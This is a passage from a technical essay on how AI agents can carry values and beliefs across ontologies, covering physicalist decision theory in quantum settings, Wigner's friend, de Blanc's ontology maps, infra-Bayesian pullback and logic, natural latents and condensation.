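Szucs proves that they do agree if every state can be reached from every other. He assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the environment and that the total loss is a sum over the rounds. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities from the Born rule. For any policy $\pi$ and $T$ rounds,

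$$L^{*}_{\mathrm{Cop}}(T)-o(T)\;\le\; L_{\mathrm{phys}}(\pi,T)\;\le\; L_{\mathrm{Cop}}(\pi,T),$$

where $L^{*}_{\mathrm{Cop}}$ is the lowest expected loss that any policy achieves under Copenhagen, and $o(T)$ stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than $T$. The lowest average loss per round is therefore the same in both theories in the limit. A policy that is optimal in one theory is also optimal in the other, up to a difference per round that shrinks to zero.

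The proof starts from the fact that no policy is likely to do much better than the optimum over many rounds. The Copenhagen probability of a lucky streak that saves a fixed amount per round falls exponentially with $T$. Theorem 4.19 can turn a small probability $p$ into roughly $\sqrt{2p}$, but this still falls exponentially. So Murphy can almost always leave out the copies with unusually good luck, and they no longer help the agent's score.

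The two theories agree only about good policies. Suppose one action rotates the qubit by 45 degrees and the other does nothing. The agent can now reach every state, but if it always does nothing, it keeps getting its first result, and the two theories still differ on how bad this policy is.

The condition is less restrictive than it looks, at least in this model. Szucs points out that repeated unitary evolution eventually brings a finite system arbitrarily close to where it started, so if one state can be reached from another, the reverse is also true. The states fall into separate groups, usually just one, with no traps within a group. If there are several, the first observation determines which one the agent is in. The best policies still agree, though the physicalist agent gives more weight to the groups with low losses.

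This guarantee is weak in practice, because a broken machine may take longer than the age of the universe to reassemble itself by such a return. The theorem's error term depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another, so an agent with an ordinary lifespan may never get near the limit.

### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory while he stays outside. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) explains why it is hard to say how Wigner should describe her. The friend and the particle are both quantum systems, so because quantum theory is linear, they should be in an entangled state that contains both results. Yet the friend has already seen one of them. She could even tell Wigner that she has seen a definite result, and his predictions would stay the same as long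 as she didn't reveal which one.

Baumann and Brukner (2019), in *Wigner's friend as a rational agent*, ask what the friend herself should expect from later measurements. Szucs extends their setting by letting her act. The particle's spin is in an equal superposition of up and down. The friend measures it and then does A or B, according to her policy. If she always does A, the laboratory ends up in the state

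$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{up},A\rangle+|\text{down},A\rangle\big).$$

Wigner then makes a measurement with four possible results, A+, A−, B+ and B−. The letter is the friend's action, and the sign shows whether the parts for "up" and "down" add or subtract. The state above is A+, so Wigner is certain to get A+. But if the friend believes that the laboratory's state collapsed when she saw the spin, she expects A+ and A− with probability ½ each.

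The disagreement can change what the friend does. Suppose she wants to keep her loss low, where the loss is 0 if Wigner gets A+, 1 if he gets A−, and 0.3 if he gets either B result.

| The friend's policy | Expected loss without collapse | Expected loss with collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A for one spin, B for the other | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A friend who believes in collapse always does B, to avoid any risk of A−. Szucs finds that the physicalist friend always does A. When she does, a Wigner who sees A+ is certain to exist, and the friend never has to decide whether the laboratory "really" collapsed.

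This separates physicalism from a collapse theory but not from its other rivals. A many-worlds theorist who applies unitary evolution to the laboratory would also choose A. Baumann and Brukner propose that the friend use a modified Born rule that takes Wigner's perspective into account. *Respecting One's Fellow* (2020) defends QBism, which treats quantum probabilities as an agent's personal degrees of belief. It denies that standard quantum theory requires the friend to calculate with the collapsed states. If the experiment is repeated many times, the friend will typically revise her probabilities after each round.

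*The Extended Wigner’s Friend, Many-and Single-Worlds and Reasoning from Observation* argues from similar thought experiments that every interpretation with a subjective collapse fails. Anyone who reasons from an observation must allow that a later quantum process may erase it. The friend who chooses B does not allow for this, even though Wigner's measurement acts on her memory as well as the particle. But the paper also holds that these experiments do not distinguish single-world theories from many-worlds theories. The case is therefore evidence against a naive use of collapse, and physicalism is one of several ways to avoid that use.

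### Was Kosoy fair to the rivals?

One commenter on Kosoy's review argued that Wigner's friend does not make the Copenhagen interpretation inconsistent. Wigner and the friend disagree about when the collapse happened, but not about any result that either of them obtains. The interpretation remains consistent if it is only an instrument for predicting observations and "collapse" does not name a real process. This is a good defence of Copenhagen as physics, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's complaint about the unobserved chair, because such an instrument doesn't help an agent that cares about something other than observations.

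The commenter also thought that Kosoy had treated several versions of many-worlds as one. If the branches form a coherent superposition, the amplitudes already supply weights through the Born rule. The question is open for branches that decoherence has separated, meaning they can no longer interfere. An experimenter in one such branch can ignore the others, but someone who wants to do ethics across all of them might need weights.

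Some defenders of many-worlds also claim to derive the probabilities. In *Physical Probability and Locality in No-Collapse Quantum Theory*, Saunders starts from simple postulates, and only one of them, a locality condition, is new. The postulates imply that if a quantum state is a sum of parts with equal amplitudes, all the parts are equally probable. For example, if a state divides into three such parts and the chair is at the table in two of them, the probability of "at the table" is ⅔. Critics can reject the postulates, but defending Kosoy's claim that many-worlds has no rule for probabilities requires answering this argument.

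Her own theory is weaker here than her review suggests, because Szucs assumes the Born rule. He assumes it for all measurements on the universe, not just for what the agent observes, and the theorem shows that the agent's experiences roughly follow it. This is a real result about copies of agents, but it doesn't explain why the Born rule holds.

An earlier computationalist paper, *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), also looks for the Born rule in the computations that a quantum world carries out, but it rejects Bohm's theory for a different reason than Kosoy does. On a computationalist view, adding a single set of particles has a negligible effect on the probabilities of observations, so the particles cannot play the role that Bohm's theory gives them. The paper is more cautious than Kosoy about the preferred frame of reference, which it counts as a disadvantage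 while holding that it is too early to dismiss a theory for that reason.

Kosoy's comparison also leaves out views that question whether quantum theory describes the physical world at all. Many physicists and some philosophers have raised this question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory*. QBism, a prominent example, puts an agent at the centre, as physicalism does, but makes probabilities much more personal. Berghofer (2024), in *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification*, explains that QBism regards even a prediction with probability one as a subjective judgement, which most philosophers and physicists find too subjective.

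Another reader asked how probability distributions could capture interference, in which amplitudes cancel each other out. Kosoy replied that no theorem forbids describing quantum phenomena with random processes, and that Bohm's theory does so. Bell's inequality rules out such descriptions only if they are local, meaning that no influence travels faster than light. She thinks the inequality doesn't apply to Szucs's model, which uses sets of contributions and allows several worlds at once. The model might therefore be local in some sense, but she doesn't know whether it is.

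The commenter also complained more broadly that the approach is circular. Kosoy wants a theory of knowledge and metaphysics to interpret physics, but the commenter thought that metaphysics depends on the right interpretation of physics, which depends on a theory of knowledge. One model's success cannot break this circle, but it does show that the bridge transform gives sensible results for quantum mechanics, which Kosoy and Appel did not specifically have in mind when they designed it. Kosoy says she was not sure beforehand that it would work.

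### What the model leaves out

Szucs calls his model a toy. It has a built-in boundary between agent and environment, which physicalism was supposed to remove, and a fixed measurement carries information across that boundary. The computational universe contains only the agent's policy. Szucs also stipulates that the policy affects how the world evolves, whereas a full theory would have to explain how such an agent came to exist.

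He sketches what a more realistic version would need. Its programs would include physics calculations, such as checking whether the eleventh decimal digit of some quantity in a quantum field theory is 7. Most computational universes would then contradict themselves, for instance by making the same digit both 3 and 7. The hypothesis would have to exclude enough of them to leave a usable model of physics. The agent's source code would enter through a "theory of origin" that describes how the world produces the agent. One could measure how strongly the agent is present in the world by how much the world would vary with the agent's policy. Nobody has yet formalised this.

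Szucs also expects the approach to extend naturally to relativistic physics because it privileges no particular measurements, but his proofs cover only an agent that acts in discrete steps up to a fixed time limit. A robot whose values are about furniture still needs someone to restate those values as a monotone loss on computations. The model does this only for losses on the experiences of the agent or of another observer, such as Wigner, so it doesn't yet handle the chair in the unobserved room.

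Kosoy adds that the results need to be rechecked for the version of the theory without the monotonicity principle. Some may fail, because both the upper bound in Theorem 4.19 and the qubit counterexample use the rule that a finer description never contradicts a coarser one. The conservative bridge transform breaks this rule. Szucs's intersection of beliefs from different sets of measurements could then shrink to the empty contribution, which would give the agent no information about which of its copies exist.

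## Translating directly between two ontologies

Under physicalism, the robot's designers must restate its values as a loss on computations. They could avoid this with a map from the robot's new ontology directly to its old one. Peter de Blanc proposed a way to compute such a map in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

De Blanc imagines an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, and quantum theory has no clearly defined atoms. He rejects defining utility on the agent's inputs alone, because the agent might tamper with them.

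### A map between two small models

His ontologies are models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts and the model moves to a new state, which produces an observation. The matrix $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $x$, and the matrix $A$ contains the probabilities of the observations in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations.

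The map $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution. A companion map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, it translates its state into the old model, applies the action there, and translates the result back. The agent chooses the two maps to minimise

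$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here $D$ adds up, over all states, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows the paper's text.)

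De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. The last column below shows his map applied to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third square |
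|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

These are sensible answers. He adds that translating a state to the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original information, but this overstates the recovery in the middle of the new corridor. A state that starts on square 3 returns there with probability only 0.276, and it is more likely to end up on square 2 or 4.

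### When two maps fit equally well

The agent can tell the left end of the corridor from the right. Suppose instead that the robot's old ontology has two states, with the chair to the left or to the right of the table. "Push" moves the chair to the other side, and "wait" leaves it where it is. The camera shows the same picture in both states. The new ontology has states $a$ and $b$, which behave exactly as the old two do. The robot wants the chair on the left.

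| Map | Score in bits (lower is better) | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ is left, $b$ is right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ is right, $b$ is left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each is left or right with probability ½ | 8 | ½ | ½ |

The top two maps are perfect, and they give the robot opposite goals. Labels can't be used to choose between them, because de Blanc requires that the map depend only on the structure of the models. If the robot averages the two maps, its utility no longer depends on where the chair is.

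A small difference in what the camera shows would make the best map unique. Suppose the camera shows "left" with probability 0.6 when the chair is on the left and 0.4 when it is on the right, and that $a$ and $b$ have the same two probabilities. The correct map still scores 0, while the swapped map now scores 0.47. But a search that improves the map in small steps can get stuck on the swapped map, because any slight change to it mixes the two states, which worsens the predictions about pushing and waiting more than it improves those about the camera. In the corridor test, de Blanc ran this kind of search from random starting points, found several such local optima, and reported the best of ten runs.

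### Quantum states and hidden constraints

The method does not cover the move from classical to quantum physics that motivated it. The method requires finitely many states, but even a single qubit has infinitely many possible state vectors. De Blanc lists continuous models among the extensions still to be made, and says that his method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* raises a further doubt about whether the translated utilities respect the relations between states. For example, suppose one device tosses a coin to prepare a qubit in either state 0 or state 1, and another tosses a coin to prepare it in one of the two superpositions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. No measurement of the qubit can reveal which device prepared it, so an agent that maximises expected utility should value the devices equally. The utilities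 of 0 and 1 must therefore have the same sum as those of the two superpositions. But suppose a map matches 1 with "chair by the window" and the other three states with "chair at the table". If a robot assigns utility 1 to the chair being at the table and 0 to it being by the window, the sums are 1 and 2. According to the post, there is no apparent reason why de Blanc's method should avoid such results.

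The post's own proposal is to define rewards on instrumental states, which specify how likely every future observation is under every course of action. Each state in an ontology that makes predictions corresponds to an instrumental state, so one reward function works for all such ontologies. The reward must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. A theorem in the post shows that these are exactly the rewards an agent can estimate without bias by some experiment that is certain to end.

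An agent can therefore value things it doesn't currently see. In the post's example, a paperclip maker uses levers to shape metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but then the machinery ruins whatever is inside. It can still want paperclips in the closed box, because it could have looked. An agent can't, however, prefer one state to another if no experiment could distinguish them. This restriction removes the ambiguity for the robot with the blank camera, but only because the robot would have to give up its wish for the chair on the left.

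Instrumental states also don't determine how to extend a reward function that designers wrote for one ontology. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers choosing an extension with the smallest slope, though there is usually more than one, or the extension with the shortest description. It leaves the question open.

### Carrying a belief back along a map

In infra-Bayesianism, an agent that already has a map between ontologies can use it in both directions. Earlier, a map $g$ merged "left" and "right" into "at the table", and the pushforward carried the robot's belief from fine states to coarse ones. The pullback carries a belief from coarse states to fine ones. For a coarse belief $\Theta$, it is the set of all contributions on the fine states whose pushforward belongs to $\Theta$:

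$$g^*\Theta = \{\theta : g_*\theta \in \Theta\}.$$

This is the largest set that fits, so it is the least informative belief. Suppose the robot thinks that the chair is on the left with probability 0.4, on the right with probability 0.2, and by the window with probability 0.4. The pushforward gives "at the table" a probability of 0.6. After the pullback, the probability of "left" can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and "right" gets the rest of the 0.6. An act with utility 1 if the chair is on the left was worth 0.4 and is now worth 0.

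The robot gets the same values if it keeps its coarse belief and gives each coarse state the highest loss among the fine states in it. Translating a belief from coarse to fine and back loses nothing if every coarse state has at least one fine state. If the furniture ontology includes a chair hovering in mid-air and no arrangement of atoms corresponds to it, the pullback drops the probability of that state. The robot then treats the hovering chair as a contradiction, like a false prediction by Omega.

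The two operations can also connect ontologies when neither refines the other. If the furniture and atom ontologies both map to the robot's camera pictures, the robot can push a belief about furniture forward to pictures and then pull it back to atoms. The result includes everything the pictures imply about the atoms and leaves the rest open, such as whether there is a chair in a dark corner.

### Four forms of hypothesis

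Hypotheses can differ in form as well as in their states. Kosoy and Appel classify them by whether they describe the world from outside or from the agent's position, and by whether they describe whole histories or single steps.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | A belief about complete histories of the room, robot included | A belief about the room's initial state, and a rule for what each state leads to |
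| First-person | For each policy, a belief about the robot's actions and observations over time | A belief about the initial state, and a rule that gives the next state and observation for each action |

The models with finitely many states are first-person and dynamic. To turn a third-person static hypothesis into a first-person one, the robot takes a policy, updates on having that policy, and keeps only its actions and observations. Nirvana doesn't need to be added separately, because it appears when the update removes histories that contradict the policy.

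This step needs a rule for deriving the robot's policy and observations from the state of the room, which is again a bridge rule. The step also loses everything the robot never observes, such as whether the chair in the picture is real or only a photograph over the lens. Kosoy and Appel leave open how much an agent can infer about hidden states from a first-person hypothesis. They also don't know whether two third-person hypotheses with the same first-person consequences can always be translated into each other.

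Translating from steps to whole histories only requires working out the steps, though a first-person history leaves out the hidden states. Translating from whole histories to steps is possible in the third person under ordinary probability theory if the next state depends only on the present one. If it also depends on the past, the agent has to encode the entire history in the initial state.

A first-person hypothesis can become a third-person one only if the states have room for the way the world responds to the robot's policy. There are three main choices:

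- If a state consists of a policy and a history, it can represent any such response, including Omega's in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.
- If a state is only a history, it can represent pseudocausal problems, such as the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail.
- If a state is an environment that reacts only to actions, the world can't respond to plans that the agent doesn't carry out.

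For each choice, Kosoy and Appel prove that the robot gets the same result whichever route it takes between the four forms. Translating between the choices, however, can lose information. Going from policies and histories to histories alone loses part of what makes the transparent problem distinctive, while going from histories to environments preserves everything if Nirvana is added.

### A logic for hypotheses

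Translations would be easier to define if all hypotheses were sentences of one formal language. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops Kosoy's idea for such a language. The language has types, which stand for sets of states, and ways to combine them, including the disjoint union. A predicate on a type is an ultracontribution, so a statement about the chair can be a belief instead of just true or false. "And" is the intersection of two beliefs, and "or" is the smallest belief that contains both. Pullback acts as substitution, turning a statement about furniture into one about atoms.

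The language would give every hypothesis a length, so an agent could have the simplicity prior that physicalism still lacks. For example, nine sentences describe a world with two observations in which one action repeats the last observation and the other switches it. If several models satisfy the same sentences, the agent could exclude that description or combine the models with "or".

The full language needs an interpretation in which all its operations are continuous, and the project got stuck on finding one. Intersection, for example, can be discontinuous. Suppose one belief is certain that a lamp's brightness is 50 and another that it is $50 + 1/n$. For every $n$ the beliefs contradict each other, so their intersection contains only the empty contribution. In the limit they agree, and their intersection contains a full probability distribution. Pullback can also be discontinuous in this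 way.

Allowing discontinuous operations creates a different problem, because two pullbacks in a row may no longer equal a single pullback along the combined map. Suppose a dimmer lamp counts as "on" if its brightness is above 0. The belief that it is on would pull back to the belief that the brightness is above 0, but beliefs must be closed sets, so the pullback also includes the limit, a brightness of exactly 0. An unplugged lamp has that brightness, so a second pullback allows the lamp to be unplugged. A single pullback along the combined map rules this out, because that map sends an unplugged lamp to "off". A robot that translated from furniture to atoms through an intermediate ontology could therefore reach a different belief than if it had translated directly.

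*Infra-Bayesian Logic* also tries wider classes of maps and a modified definition of beliefs, without success. A restricted language for finite sets works and covers all the examples in the post, but it can't include predicates about predicates, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs about even a two-state lamp. It remains unclear whether the obstacle is technical or a sign of something deeper.

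### Concepts that another agent must share

All these methods start from two given ontologies. A different approach is to look for concepts that can be translated into any reasonable ontology. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains these quantities with a latent variable, which the agent infers rather than observes. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be.

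Bob's latent has to satisfy a condition called mediation: once its value is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so it explains everything that connects them. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ must satisfy mediation too, and also redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to determine it:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

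Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. This condition is sufficient because Bob's latent must contain any information that both observables contain. It is necessary because Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

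Suppose the robot has two cameras in the room, and the only information their pictures share is whether the lamp is on. The lamp's state is then a natural latent. If the atomic theory gives the same probabilities for the pictures, and its variables explain the connection between the pictures, then those variables determine whether the lamp is on. The dictionary from atoms to this part of the furniture ontology must therefore exist, although the theorem doesn't supply it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

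The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions fail. Suppose the lamp is on half the time and each camera misreports it in 10 percent of cases, independently of the other. The lamp still explains the connection between the reports, but after one report the robot has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. If $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$ are the errors in mediation and redundancy, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most

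$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}} = 0 + 2\times 0.47 = 0.94 \text{ bits}.$$

The lamp has only one bit of uncertainty, so this guarantee is nearly useless. With three independent reports from each camera, the bound falls to 0.28 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work out a stronger case, in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The coin's bias determines the result for a batch to within about 0.12 bits.

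Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one requires a quantity that each of the two observables fully determines, and the observables must be independent given its value. The theorem also assumes that each agent has a single probability distribution and that the two agents agree on the observables in question. An infra-Bayesian robot with a credal set for its camera pictures doesn't meet these assumptions as stated.

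### Condensation

Often only some of the observables share a piece of information. Suppose the robot has three cameras. All three show whether it is day or night, cameras 1 and 2 also show whether the lamp is on, and each camera has one random pixel of its own. The time of day, the lamp and the three pixels are independent, with one bit of uncertainty each. No natural latent exists for all three cameras, because it would have to include the lamp to explain why cameras 1 and 2 agree about it, and camera 3 doesn't show the lamp.

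Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with such cases by allowing a separate latent for each group of observables. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* describes how the theory scores a set of latents. For any selection of observables, the score is the total uncertainty in the latents that contribute to at least one selected observable. Each latent adds only the uncertainty that remains once the latents for larger groups containing its group are known. The score is never lower than the uncertainty in the selected observables, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every selection.

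| Selection | Uncertainty in bits | Score with separate latents | Score with one latent for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Camera 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cameras 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The separate latents are a perfect condensation. In general, a perfect condensation requires that any one observable in a group determine the group's latent, and that the latents depend on one another only in a certain hierarchical way. The latents that contribute to an observable must also be enough to reconstruct it.

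Eisenstat proves that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, then each agent's latents for a group of observables and all larger groups containing it are a function of the other agent's. The latents for the group alone need not match. For instance, one agent could replace the other's variable "the lamp is on" with "the lamp is on if and only if it is day". The result is also a perfect condensation, but nobody can work out the lamp's state from the new variable without knowing whether it is day. A robot that wants the lamp on would have to translate its goal into a statement about both variables.

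When the scores are only nearly perfect, some information about a group can end up in the latents for neighbouring groups. A more general result, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, covers this case. Recovering one agent's collection may require a somewhat larger collection from the other, and the remaining uncertainty depends on how far the latents are from a perfect condensation. The summary gives an example with 36 points in four clusters. A single point gives a fairly accurate but inexact estimate of its cluster's location, so the natural description of the data by clusters is only nearly perfect.

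Natural latents are a special case of this theory. Any natural latent can serve as the latent for the whole group in a condensation, with twice the error. A condensation yields a natural latent for a group when the observables in that group share no further information in smaller groups.

### What each method needs

| Method | What must be shared beforehand | What it carries over | Is the result unique? |
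|---|---|---|---|
| Map between finite models | Actions and observations | Values | No, if the models have symmetries |
| Instrumental rewards | Actions and observations | Values | Yes, once someone has defined the reward on instrumental states |
| Pullback | A map between the sets of states | Beliefs | Yes, but it leaves open whatever the map merges |
| Third-person to first-person | A rule for reading the agent's policy and observations off the state | Beliefs | Yes, but the way back is not |
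| Infra-Bayesian logic | A language and a workable interpretation | Beliefs | Not always, since one description can have several models |
| Natural latents | Predictions about the observables, and a way to divide them up | Concepts, and values stated in them | Yes, apart from the names of the values |
| Condensation | The same as for natural latents | Concepts, and values stated in them | Only for a latent together with those for larger groups |

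The methods for transferring values between ontologies all depend on what the agent can observe. Each observable must reveal a natural latent, so a chair's side of the table can't be one if no camera shows it. The map between finite models will still assign the chair a side, possibly arbitrarily. The robot has more reason to rely on the map where the old ontology's concepts are also natural latents.

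Natural latents and condensation also require the old and new theories to make the same predictions about the relevant observables. The furniture and atomic theories disagree about cases such as the chair leg that chars next to a heater. The guarantee that the atomic theory contains a variable for the chair's position therefore applies only to observations on which the two theories agree, and it doesn't determine whether the charred remains are a chair.
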